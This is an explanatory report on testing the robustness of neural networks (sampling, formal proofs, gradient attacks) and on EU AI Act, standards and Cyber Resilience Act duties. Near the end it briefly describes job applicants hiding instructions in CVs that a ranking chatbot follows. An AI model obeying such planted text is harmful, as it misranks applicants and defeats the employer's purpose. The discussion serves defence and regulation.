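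Statistical reliability engineering is useful when failures are rare. The tester generates random perturbations, estimates the probability that one will violate the chosen property, and compares it with a critical probability set in advance. If 1,000 random trials produce no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing by simple sampling that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. One method in the draft, multi-level splitting, works in stages. The tester finds perturbations that lower the network's score for the right answer relative to the others, then searches near those for ones that lower it further. If one perturbation in ten passes each of six stages, the estimated probability is one in a million, and a few thousand trials at each stage may be enough.

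Under the same heading, the draft includes two measures of a network's uncertainty. Entropy is low when the network gives nearly all the probability to one answer. With two possible answers, it is 1 bit for an even split and about 0.08 bits for 99 to 1. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same input many times with different units switched off at random, and measures how much the answers vary. Fifty runs take about fifty times as much computing as one. Both measures can help find doubtful cases, but entropy is also low when a network is 99 per cent sure of a wrong answer.

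Separability methods estimate how large a perturbation must be to change the network's decision. If a network prefers "refer" by a margin of 0.5, and that margin can fall by at most 3 per unit of change in the inputs, no change smaller than about 0.17 (0.5 divided by 3) can reverse the decision. This maximum rate is very difficult to compute exactly for a large network, so the method samples slopes near the input and estimates the maximum using extreme value statistics. If the sample misses a steep spot, the network looks more robust than it is.

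Curvature methods assume that real inputs occupy a small, orderly part of all possible inputs. Lung scans, for instance, vary in a limited number of ways, although each contains a million pixels. The network maps the real inputs to a surface of outputs. The argument is that small changes in the input matter less when this surface is simpler and flatter, but a flat surface can still be steep, so a small change in the input can have a large effect on the output.

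The draft recommends separability and curvature methods for comparing models and advises against using them alone as an absolute assessment, though this is only a recommendation. A buyer who receives a curvature score as proof of robustness should still ask for a drop in performance, a failure rate or a violation probability.

### How much a pass proves

Suppose the supplier's network classifies 94 per cent of 2,000 normal scans correctly, and 88 per cent of 2,000 different scans with added noise. The drop of 6 percentage points is below the threshold of 7, so the network passes.

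Another 4,000 scans would have given a slightly different drop. The standard error measures how much such a result typically varies by chance:

√(0.94 × 0.06 / 2,000 + 0.88 × 0.12 / 2,000) = 0.009, or 0.9 percentage points

A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured drop, from about 4.2 to 7.8 points, so the true drop may exceed 7 points.

The draft does not require this interval. A system "shall be considered robust" if the measured drop is below the threshold, however few scans the tester used. The draft mentions confidence intervals only in an example about retraining a network on resampled data. Part 1 describes "an appropriate statistical test" as the way to decide whether a network is robust enough, but it is a technical report and cannot impose requirements.

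This omission helps suppliers of weak networks. If the true drop is 8 points, the network should fail, but it has about a one in seven chance of passing with 2,000 scans in each set. With only 200 in each set, the chance rises to 37 per cent, because results from small samples vary more. If the supplier runs five separate tests with 2,000 scans in each set, the same network has a 54 per cent chance of passing at least once. Under Part 1, a team that misses its objective returns to an earlier step, where it may change the metrics or plan new tests. That is sensible during development, but a buyer should ask how many times the supplier ran the final test.

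A stricter rule would require the whole interval to lie below the threshold. With 2,000 scans in each set, a good network with a true drop of 6 points would fail this rule about four times in five. If the measured drop were 6 points, the supplier would need about 6,200 scans in each set to pass. The extra testing seems justified for a cancer detector, but may not be for software that sorts holiday photographs.

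Testing the same scans with and without noise requires fewer scans. If adding noise changes the network's output from right to wrong on 130 of 2,000 scans and from wrong to right on 10, the drop is again 6 points. The interval, however, narrows to about 4.9 to 7.1 points, with half as many original scans.

ISO's draft technical report *Sampling-based conformity assessment* covers the use of prior information in deciding whether to accept products based on samples, and its scope includes AI classifiers. A future edition of Part 3 could refer to such methods, or simply require the tester to report an interval.

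### Proving that an answer cannot change

A formal method can prove that a network gives the right answer for every input in a region. Under Part 2, the team describes the network as an exact mathematical model, states the requirement mathematically, and applies a formal method to check whether the model meets the requirement. The result is a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive answer.

A tiny network is enough to show how this works. It has two inputs, x₁ = 1.0 and x₂ = 0.5, which could be the brightness of two patches in a scan. Its two hidden units use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

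- a = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)
- b = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- margin = a − b − 1

The network outputs "refer" if the margin is positive. For the original inputs, a is 1.5 and b is 0, so the margin is 0.5. The margin must stay positive when each input changes by up to a given amount.

Interval bounds, a simple form of abstract interpretation, follow the lowest and highest possible values through the network. The lowest value of 2x₁ − x₂, for example, combines the lowest x₁ with the highest x₂.

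| Quantity | Each input changes by up to 0.1 | Each input changes by up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| x₂ | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 2x₁ − x₂ | 1.2 to 1.8 | 0.9 to 2.1 |
| x₂ − x₁ | −0.7 to −0.3 | −0.9 to −0.1 |
| a | 1.2 to 1.8 | 0.9 to 2.1 |
| b | 0 | 0 |
| Margin | 0.2 to 0.8 | −0.1 to 1.1 |

For changes of up to 0.1, the margin is at least 0.2. This proves that the answer stays the same for all the infinitely many inputs in that range.

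For changes of up to 0.2, the lower bound is negative. This alone does not show that the network can fail, because interval bounds can be too pessimistic. But the inputs (0.8, 0.7) provide a counterexample, with a = 0.9, b = 0 and a margin of −0.1, so the network changes its answer to "no action". The worst possible margin is 0.5 minus three times the permitted change, so the exact limit is one-sixth, or about 0.17.

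The result can be inconclusive because the method ignores how quantities depend on each other. For example, if two units in a network both output x₁ and the margin is the first minus the second plus 0.05, the margin is always 0.05. But if x₁ ranges from 0.9 to 1.1, interval analysis combines the lowest value of the first unit with the highest value of the second, which gives a lower bound of −0.15 for the margin. A more precise method, such as a solver that uses the same x₁ for both units, would prove the network stable.

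The first network can also pass a statistical test despite a known failure. If a tester adds random noise of up to 0.2 to each input, with all values equally likely, the answer changes in 1 of 64 cases (about 1.6 per cent). Twenty noisy trials would miss the problem 73 per cent of the time. With a critical probability of 2 per cent, the network would pass under the draft of Part 3, although an attacker who knew about the inputs (0.8, 0.7) could make it fail every time.

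An attacker can search for them systematically. The fast gradient sign method, one of the attacks that the draft suggests for measuring adversarial robustness, calculates whether raising or lowering each input reduces the margin. In this network it lowers x₁ and raises x₂, reaching (0.8, 0.7) in one step. Projected gradient descent, also in the draft, takes many smaller steps and often finds failures that a single step misses. The tester attacks every sample within a fixed maximum perturbation and reports the share that the network then gets wrong. A weak attack makes the network look more robust than it is, so the report should name the attack and its settings.

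Most proofs of this kind are local, so each covers only the neighbourhood of one input. If the supplier proves stability around 1,700 of its 2,000 test scans, none of those proofs applies to the next patient's scan. The supplier can estimate that about 85 per cent of similar scans would have the same protection, but this is again a statistical claim. Global proofs cover every permitted input. They are easier to specify when each input has a clear meaning, such as the distance or speed of an approaching aircraft, than when the inputs are pixels.

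### Larger networks and language models

ISO says that formal methods apply to all types of neural network, but acknowledges that they can have trouble scaling. Much of the difficulty comes from units that may be either on or off within the permitted range. In the table above, a was always positive and b always zero, so there was only one case to check. An exact method may have to check both states of every undecided unit. With 30 such units there can be over a billion combinations, and a large network has far more than 30. Good solvers rule out many combinations without checking them individually, but the worst case still grows exponentially with the number of undecided units.

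Interval bounds are much faster because they need only one pass through the network, but they lose precision during that pass. If two quantities each lie between 0.9 and 1.1, their product lies between 0.81 and 1.21, a range twice as wide. Multiplying two quantities with that range doubles the width again, to about 0.8. After many layers, the bounds may be too wide to prove anything.

Most language models are transformers, which use self-attention to combine information from different parts of a text, weighting each part according to the others. The calculation multiplies uncertain quantities together, and changing one word can affect the representation of every other word. In 2023 ISO called self-attention layers the most challenging part of verifying a transformer. Part 2 describes a method that divides each layer into simpler operations and handles them in turn, so proofs about transformers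 are possible. But proving that a chatbot will behave well in any conversation is much harder than proving a property of one small text classifier.

Text also makes the domain harder to describe. Words have no obvious equivalent to a slight change in a scan's brightness. A team could define the permitted change as replacing words with synonyms. A sentence of ten words, each with four synonyms, then has nearly ten million versions, and some will not mean quite the same as the original.

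Statistical methods are easier to apply to language models, because the tester only needs to run the model. In the draft's typing-error test, for example, the tester swaps neighbouring characters and checks whether the output changes. For a chatbot that writes free text, the tester must also decide when two answers count as the same. Comparing the wording is not enough, because "take two tablets a day" and "one tablet every twelve hours" give the same daily dose in different words, while "take two tablets" and "take ten tablets" differ by only one word. If the tester uses another AI model to judge the answers, that model's mistakes affect the measured failure rate.

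SC 42 is developing separate documents for such systems. In June 2026 ISO listed a committee draft on evaluation methods for natural language processing. It also listed an early project in the ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing, which covers the quality of generative systems that answer text prompts. Until these are ready, a chatbot supplier can use the ISO/IEC 24029 procedure but has to design much of the test itself.

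### Who should set the threshold

The draft of Part 3 requires the tester to set a threshold before the assessment, taking account of the task, domain, context, existing knowledge and good practice. The documentation must justify the choice, but the draft sets no minimum, so a supplier may permit a drop of 2 points or 20.

There is a good case for this flexibility, because the same drop in accuracy can matter much more for one network than for another. A fall from 99.9 to 98.9 per cent multiplies the number of errors by eleven, whereas a fall from 70 to 69 per cent adds only one error to every thirty. A missed tumour is also worse than a misfiled holiday photograph. Part 1 similarly describes the evaluation of robustness as case-specific because organisations need different goals and metrics. A single threshold for every neural network would probably be too lax for medical diagnosis and too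 strict for sorting photographs.

Suppliers can choose thresholds they expect to meet. If a team sets no threshold at the start of a project, the draft requires it to set one during development, "considering a baseline performance evaluation". A supplier could measure a drop of 6 points in a trial run, set the threshold at 7, and then carry out the official assessment. It would meet the requirement to set the threshold in advance, even though it already had a good idea of the result.

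User-set thresholds also make test results hard to compare. One supplier's network may pass with an accuracy drop of 6 points against a threshold of 7, while a rival's fails with a drop of 4 against a threshold of 3. If both suppliers used the same perturbations and their networks were similarly accurate on normal scans, a hospital that looked only at whether each network passed would buy the worse one. The drops themselves are not comparable if one supplier added twice as much noise as the other.

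It would be better for ISO to standardise the method and for someone who bears the risk, or represents those who do, to set the threshold. The hospital could write it into the contract, and a regulator or a medical device standard could set a minimum for all suppliers. The planned European robustness standard might do so for some high-risk systems. Part 1 allows this, since relevant stakeholders can approve the decision criteria before testing begins. A low permitted drop in accuracy should also come with a minimum accuracy under perturbation.

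Buyers who cannot set the threshold can still ask for the measurements behind the pass or fail result. The most useful are the accuracy on normal and perturbed data, the strength of each perturbation and the number of test cases. With these, the hospital can apply its own threshold and calculate its own interval.

### After the network goes into use

A network may change between testing in the laboratory and use in the hospital. Engineers often store its weights with less precision to make it run faster, which can invalidate an earlier proof of robustness. If compression changed the 2 in the small network above to 1.75, the original inputs would still give the right answer, with a margin of 0.25. But a change of 0.1 in each input could now reduce the margin to −0.025, making the answer wrong. ISO/IEC recommend using statistical methods to check the effects of such changes. Any such check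 must account for the new arithmetic where applicable, including changes in the order of calculations, which can affect rounding.

Once the network is in operation, the organisation must regularly collect data that represent its actual use and test the network on them against the original thresholds. The frequency depends on the risk. The draft does not specify a sample size, although a small sample may reveal little. With 200 scans a month, the hospital could measure an accuracy of 94 per cent only to within about 3 points either way, so it could easily miss a real fall to 92 per cent.

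The correct answers may also arrive late. If the network outputs "no action", the hospital might not learn for a year that the patient had a tumour. Targeted tests can partly make up for this delay because they need no diagnosis. Each month, staff could rotate the latest scans slightly and count how many of the network's outputs change. A rising count would be an early warning, for instance that a new scanner produces images unlike those in the original tests.

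If the organisation plans a fuller re-evaluation, perhaps halfway through the system's life, it must repeat the original tests and document how both the network and the domain have changed. By then, the hospital may have bought different scanners or started treating more children. The draft also recommends a final assessment when the organisation retires the network, so that the developers of its replacement know which conditions caused problems.

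## Showing robustness under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will make much of this testing and monitoring a legal duty for providers of high-risk systems. A provider is usually the company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name. It has to determine whether the system is high-risk, meet the requirements of Articles 9 to 15, document its evidence, complete a conformity assessment, attach a CE mark and monitor the system in use. Under European product law, manufacturers can normally follow a standard that specifies what evidence is enough. The standard for AI robustness is still being prepared, so for now each provider has to justify for itself why its evidence is enough.

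### Which systems are high-risk, and from when

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, which include ranking job applicants and identifying people by their faces. Annex I lists the EU's product safety laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs a third-party assessment under these laws. The hospital's chest-scan network would normally qualify, because EU medical device law requires a third-party assessment of most diagnostic software.

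The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for both groups. Those for Annex III uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for products start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have begun. Its preamble gives late standards and the slow creation of national authorities as the reasons for the delay.

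| System | Why it is high-risk | Duties start | Who assesses conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that ranks job applicants | Use in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | The provider |
| Software that identifies people in a crowd by their faces | Use in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | A notified body, unless the provider has applied harmonised standards or common specifications for all the requirements |
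| Network that reads chest scans | Product under medical device law | 2 August 2028 | A notified body, as medical device law requires |
| AI that stops a saw when a hand comes near | Safety component under machinery law | By 2 August 2028, through new rules in the machinery law | Whoever the machinery law requires |

The Omnibus also narrowed what counts as a safety component. A lift might use AI to detect a hand between the doors and to predict which floor to wait at. Detecting the hand counts, but predicting the floor only saves passengers time, so it does not count unless its failure could hurt someone.

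A provider can treat a system listed in Annex III as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only converts CVs into a common format. The provider must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The exemption never covers profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate people, so the chatbot that ranks applicants remains high-risk.

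If the first unit of a model reaches the EU market before the high-risk requirements start to apply, the provider can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design stays unchanged. A supplier that sells one copy of its chest-scan network in July 2028 could therefore sell it for years without having to show robustness under Article 15, although medical device law would still apply. This rewards suppliers for launching early and then leaving a system unchanged, even if a redesign would make it safer. A hospital buying in 2029 would need to know when the first unit went on sale to tell whether the exemption could apply. For systems intended for public authorities, the 2024 text of the Act sets a final compliance date of 2 August 2030.

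### Turning test results into evidence

Article 15 gives no numbers for robustness, but other articles limit what a provider can do. Article 9 requires the provider to define metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit the system's purpose before testing against them. A company that adds noise to its scans and only then decides how large a drop in performance it can accept breaks this rule. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the accuracy and robustness that the buyer can expect, along with any known circumstances that could reduce them. The hospital therefore has a legal right to some of the figures it would otherwise have to negotiate for. Articles 10, 12 and 14, which cover data, event logs and human oversight, also matter for robustness. For example, good logs could show that most errors come from one old scanner.

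The provider collects the evidence in the technical documentation that Article 11 requires. This includes the metrics, the test data and the test reports, which the people responsible must date and sign. The Omnibus allows small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, to use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. Their systems must still meet the same requirements.

A provider that has not applied a harmonised standard must describe in detail the solutions it used instead. The provider could build on the methods in ISO/IEC 24029, but a drop in accuracy only partly describes the risk, which the Act defines by the probability and severity of harm. Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to read the scans of 10,000 patients a year, of whom 500 need a specialist. The network finds 94 per cent of these 500 when the scans are clear and 88 per cent when they are noisy,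 and a fifth of the scans are noisy. It then misses 36 patients a year, six more than if every scan were clear.

The provider can now explain what it has done about those six patients. It might, for example, have the network reject noisy scans so that staff repeat them. If the provider reported only that performance fell by 6 points against a threshold of 7, an inspector would have to guess how many people the errors affect and whether anyone had tried to protect them. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) also defines accuracy broadly, as a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for, and treats statistical accuracy as just one possible metric.

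### What a harmonised standard adds

A system that meets a cited harmonised standard is presumed to conform to the requirements the standard covers, which limits how far an inspector can second-guess the provider. For example, a future standard might allow a drop of at most 5 points under a specified level of noise. If the chest-scan network lost 4 points, an inspector who preferred 3 could not reject it for that reason alone. Without the standard, the inspector and the provider could disagree about the noise, the metric and the threshold.

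Following a draft standard gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, as the European Commission stressed in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

A standard also helps only with the requirements it covers. The European Commission requires each standard to include an "Annex Z", which matches the standard's clauses to the Act's articles and lists any relevant requirements the standard leaves out. A clause that merely refers to another standard does not count as covering that standard's subject. If a definition in the standard differs from the Act's, the Act's definition prevails. Annex Z is therefore the place to start when checking a claim of conformity.

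Authorities can still act against a system that follows every standard. Under Article 82 of the Act, if a compliant system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the authority must require the company to deal with the danger. Member states and the European Parliament can also object to a standard after it is cited. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

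Some people who helped to write the standards doubt how much compliance will prove. In *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties warned that a company could tick all the boxes for finding and correcting bias in its data "and then the harm may still be there". Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, told the Observatory that standards tend to focus on processes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. A robustness standard would have the same weakness if it required providers to run tests but set no minimum level of performance.

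### Why the first standard does not cover robustness

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard for the AI Act to complete this process. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

The quality-management standard changes little for robustness. Its annex maps it to Article 17(1), on quality management, and to part of Article 11(1), on technical documentation. Nothing in it corresponds to Article 15, which covers robustness, so complying with it creates no presumption that a system is robust. Article 17 does require providers to have procedures for testing a system before, during and after development, but compliance with any management-system standard cannot show how a particular network performs.

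A lawyer could dispute how much protection EN 18286 gives, even on quality management. Article 40 of the Act attaches the presumption of conformity to the requirements for the system itself, which end at Article 15, while Article 17, on quality management, is in the next section. The European Parliament and Council nonetheless refer to a presumption of conformity with both sections, and the Commission has treated Article 17 in the same way.

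Europe wrote this standard even though ISO/IEC 42001 already covered AI management systems. The European Commission had judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17, finding "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the purpose of the management system.

ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which may be good or bad, and relates it to the organisation's objectives. For a company that sells recruitment software, a late product launch and a sudden rise in demand are both risks in this sense. The AI Act is concerned with harm to people, such as an applicant whom the software wrongly rejects. The quality management system required by Article 17 exists to make sure that the provider complies with the Act, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 helps any organisation manage AI in line with its own goals. Much of the work can serve both, since ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an assessment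 of the system's impact on individuals, but an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate alone does not give a company a presumption of conformity with the Act.

### The missing robustness standard

The European Commission's request covers ten subjects, with separate entries on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It describes in some detail what the accuracy standards must do, but for robustness the Commission asks only for specifications that "comprehensively cover" Article 15(4). Under general rules for all ten subjects, the standards should also include test methods and objectively verifiable criteria where applicable.

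JTC 21 originally planned to cover both accuracy and robustness in prEN 18229-2, the second part of its series on trustworthiness. By July 2026, Portail Qualité listed that part as "Transparency" and showed no part on robustness. DIN, the German standards body, registered robustness as a separate Part 5 on 4 August. Its entry, under *AI trustworthiness framework*, includes a working group and a planned document number but no draft.

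The German DIN catalogue still lists Part 2 under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", with a draft dated January 2027. The summary below the title describes a standard on transparency, so an engineer who ordered it for help with robustness tests would probably receive a document about informing users. If a supplier claims to follow prEN 18229-2, a buyer should ask which version the supplier means and what it covers.

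Little time remains to finish Part 5. CEN and CENELEC announced the public enquiry on EN 18286 in October 2025, so that standard took about a year to go from enquiry to citation. At the same pace, Part 5 would have to reach enquiry by around the end of 2026 to be ready when the duties for Annex III uses begin, and by the summer of 2027 for the duties on products. Providers also need time to run the tests, so a citation just before the duties begin would help them little.

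The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027. Under EU law a harmonised standard must be based on a Commission request, so a later robustness standard would need an extended or new one. The Commission can issue one, as it did when it replaced its first request, from 2023, after CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. The Omnibus also obliges the Commission to request further standards that help companies meet the AI Act and product safety laws together, and it could renew the robustness request at the same time.

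The drafters' hardest decision may be how much to let the provider decide. ISO/IEC's draft on statistical tests lets the tester choose the threshold. The European Commission, however, plans to assess European standards against a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC. Under this checklist, a standard must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible. A European standard that copied the ISO/IEC approach might not pass. Commission officials reviewed all the draft standards for the AI Act in February 2025 and found that the level of detail in the technical requirements was one of the main problems.

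No single threshold would work for every high-risk system, but the request allows specifications for particular sectors, so JTC 21 could set limits only for the uses where errors do the most harm.

### If the standard comes too late

Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own technical rules, called common specifications, if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss its deadline or deliver something inadequate, and if no suitable standard is likely to be cited within a reasonable period. CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline of 31 August 2025, which the Commission had set less than ten weeks earlier. It is debatable whether a robustness standard is likely to be cited within a reasonable period.

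Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but a provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Omnibus did not change Article 41, which contains these rules.

In February 2026 the European Commission had no plans to use this power. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate. Waiting is defensible because the committee has more experts than the Commission, and companies would not want to prepare for one text and then switch to another. But guidance gives no presumption of conformity, and a decision in late 2027 would come too late for the first group of providers. The Commission could start drafting a common specification on robustness now and drop it if Part 5 arrives in time.

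### Self-assessment, notified bodies and the CE mark

The gap in the standards affects providers differently. The provider of the job-ranking chatbot may assess its own system whether or not a standard exists, by checking its quality management system, technical documentation and development process against the Act. A provider of face-recognition software may assess its own system only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications to show compliance. Until those standards or specifications cover robustness, it needs a notified body.

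A similar rule applies to some products. Under toy safety law, for example, manufacturers can assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards for all the relevant requirements. If such a product contains a high-risk AI system, the AI Act allows self-assessment only if the manufacturer also applies harmonised standards or common specifications for all the AI requirements. A manufacturer may therefore have to pay for an outside assessment because a single standard is missing. For the hospital's network, medical device law already requires assessment by a notified body, which checks the AI requirements at the same time.

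There are good reasons to send new kinds of face recognition to an outside assessor, but the difference between the two Annex III examples is hard to justify on robustness grounds. Many people could miss out on a job because a chatbot misreads unusual CVs, and the company that profits from selling the chatbot decides whether it is robust enough. Employers who want an independent opinion will have to ask for one in the contract.

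After the assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. It must keep the declaration for ten years. A system that exists only as software can carry a digital mark. If a notified body took part, its identification number appears beside the mark. On a self-assessed system, the CE mark represents the provider's claim that it has complied with the law.

The provider must then collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The Commission has to publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027. The Omnibus dropped an earlier plan for a compulsory template, which gives companies more freedom but will make their monitoring plans harder to compare. Providers must also report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days of learning of them.

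A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. For a system that keeps learning, changes do not count as substantial if the provider described them in the documentation for the first assessment. The provider of the chest-scan network could, for instance, specify that it will retrain the network each month on scans from the same models of scanner and release an update only if the network passes the original robustness tests. Extending the network to children would require a new assessment if the documentation had not described that change.

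### Authorities and fines

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the rules for high-risk systems. They can examine a provider's documentation, test the system and order the provider to correct it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The provider normally has no more than 15 working days to comply with such an order.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has sole responsibility for supervising some AI systems. Under the Omnibus, these include most systems built on a general-purpose AI model when the same company or corporate group developed both. A recruitment chatbot from a company that also trains the underlying language model could fall under the AI Office, while a rival that licenses the same model would answer to a national authority. The AI Office also supervises AI in very large online platforms and search engines. If a system under its supervision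 needs a third-party assessment, the Commission carries out the assessment itself.

The European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office powers to demand information, inspect premises and impose fines. The Office can also make a company's promises to improve legally binding. If a national authority asks it to act, the Office has four months to say whether it will, and must give reasons if it declines.

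As adopted in 2024, the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of a provider's duties. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two limits, so one with a turnover of €10 million would pay at most €300,000. A company that gives authorities or notified bodies incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request risks a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover.

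Enforcing the robustness duty will be difficult without a standard. An authority can easily show that a provider ran no tests or set its threshold after testing. Proving that a measured drop of 6 points is inappropriate will be much harder when neither the Act nor any cited standard gives a figure. Early cases will probably concern missing evidence or obvious failures.

### Disputes over how Europe writes its standards

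The delay has weakened the main argument for leaving technical details to standards bodies, that they know the subject and can keep up with it. CEN and CENELEC reply that JTC 21 has attracted the widest participation in European AI standardisation so far. They have tried to save time by skipping the formal vote if the enquiry on a draft has a positive result. Comments from that enquiry then go into the next version. If a hospital pointed out a serious gap in the robustness tests at that stage, the first edition could still appear with the gap, be cited and protect providers until a revision replaced it.

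Critics also object to the companies' influence. Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 people who said online that they took part in JTC 21. Of these, 54 represented corporations and 24 worked for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Academia and think tanks accounted for 16 per cent and civil society for 9 per cent. The group also reported that multinationals can send experts through several countries' delegations. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who expressed very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager.

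In January 2025 the European Commission conceded that most participants came from industry, and defended this on the grounds that technical standards need industry's knowledge. A year later it cited a questionnaire from JTC 21's inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of respondents. Part of the contradiction may come from how consultants were classified. If all 24 consultants in the first count had called themselves independent, industry's share would have fallen from 55 to 38 per cent. Neither count is reliable, because the first depends on who advertises their role online and the second on who answers a questionnaire.

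The EU provides some counterweight by funding four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. Together they receive about €4.2 million a year for all their standards work, including AI. The small-business organisation leads the working group on risk and quality management. Still, Shrishak told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often begins with a blank page, and a company with an internal policy can offer it as the starting point. A robustness standard drafted this way could include tests that the company's own systems already pass.

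Access to the texts of standards is also disputed. National standards bodies sell them to help fund their work, so companies and citizens may have to pay to read rules with legal effect. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for standards on toys and nickel, and their case reached the EU's Court of Justice. In March 2024 the court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justifies their disclosure. Anyone can therefore ask the Commission for EN 18286, but the judgment did not oblige standards bodies to publish their texts free online.

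The judgment left the drafting process closed. In an April 2026 letter to the European Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman pointed out that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The Commission argues that drafts and minutes have no legal effect and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also says it does not know which companies the experts work for, because the committee's online platform shows only the national body that appointed each one.

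Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. Anjinho found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November 2026, which the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises. She accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account and reviews the substance of their work before approving it. But she encouraged the Commission to press them for more transparency and made a series of suggestions. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) made that request public two days later.

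The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to comply. Publishing the experts' employers, and the clients of those who are consultants, would be a first step that need not reveal any draft text. It would settle the argument about industry's share of the experts and show readers of the robustness standard whether the people who chose its tests work for companies that sell the systems that have to pass them.

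## Securing an AI system under EU cybersecurity rules

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attackers as well as noise and unusual inputs. Providers have more help with the cybersecurity requirement than with robustness, because CEN and CENELEC have already released a draft cybersecurity standard for comment, and compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act can count towards the requirement. The NIS2 directive also binds many of the organisations that buy AI systems, and the Cybersecurity Act provides for voluntary certificates.

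### Which law applies, and when

| Law | Whom it binds | When it applies | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 directive | Operators of important services, such as hospitals and power companies | National laws were due in October 2024 | At least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover for "essential" operators, and €7 million or 1.4 per cent for "important" ones |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of hardware and software | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 | €15 million or 2.5 per cent |
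| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III, 2 August 2028 for products | €15 million or 3 per cent |
| Cybersecurity Act | Companies that apply for a certificate | Since 2019, with a revision under negotiation | Set by each member state |

The higher of the two limits normally applies, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion risks a fine of up to €50 million under the Cyber Resilience Act.

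A maker should start with the Cyber Resilience Act, because it covers most hardware and software and some of its duties already apply. It should then check whether the system is high-risk under the AI Act. NIS2 usually affects the maker through customers, who write security requirements into their contracts. The maker should consider certification last, if at all.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to "products with digital elements", such as a job-ranking chatbot that recruiters install on their computers. If the program sends CVs to a model on the maker's own servers, the Act covers that model too, because the product could not do its job without it. A chatbot that recruiters use only through a website is generally a service and falls outside the Act. An installed program that calls another company's model is harder to classify. The Act covers remote processing only if the maker developed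 it or took responsibility for its development, so a licensed model may not be covered even though it does all the ranking.

The hospital's chest-scan network is also outside the Cyber Resilience Act, because that Act excludes medical devices, which have their own security rules. Its supplier must still meet Article 15(5) of the AI Act, but cannot do so by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act.

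From December 2027, makers of covered products must assess cybersecurity risks, release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, control access, protect data, and provide security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. The reporting duties took effect earlier, and The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) sets out the deadlines. If the chatbot's maker learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that applicants are using hidden text to move themselves up the list, and this counts as an actively exploited vulnerability, the maker must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a full notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. The final report is due within 14 days of a corrective or mitigating measure becoming available.

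A chatbot's tendency to follow instructions that applicants hide in text probably counts as a vulnerability, since the Act defines the term broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. Applicants can reword the hidden text every day, so if each wording were a new vulnerability, the maker would have to file reports constantly. It makes more sense to report the chatbot's general tendency as one vulnerability.

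The Commission published guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026. It runs to more than 80 pages and is not binding, but authorities and notified bodies are likely to consult it, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Guidance on how the Act interacts with the AI Act may come later, according to Product Compliance Institute's *Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), which covers the earlier draft.

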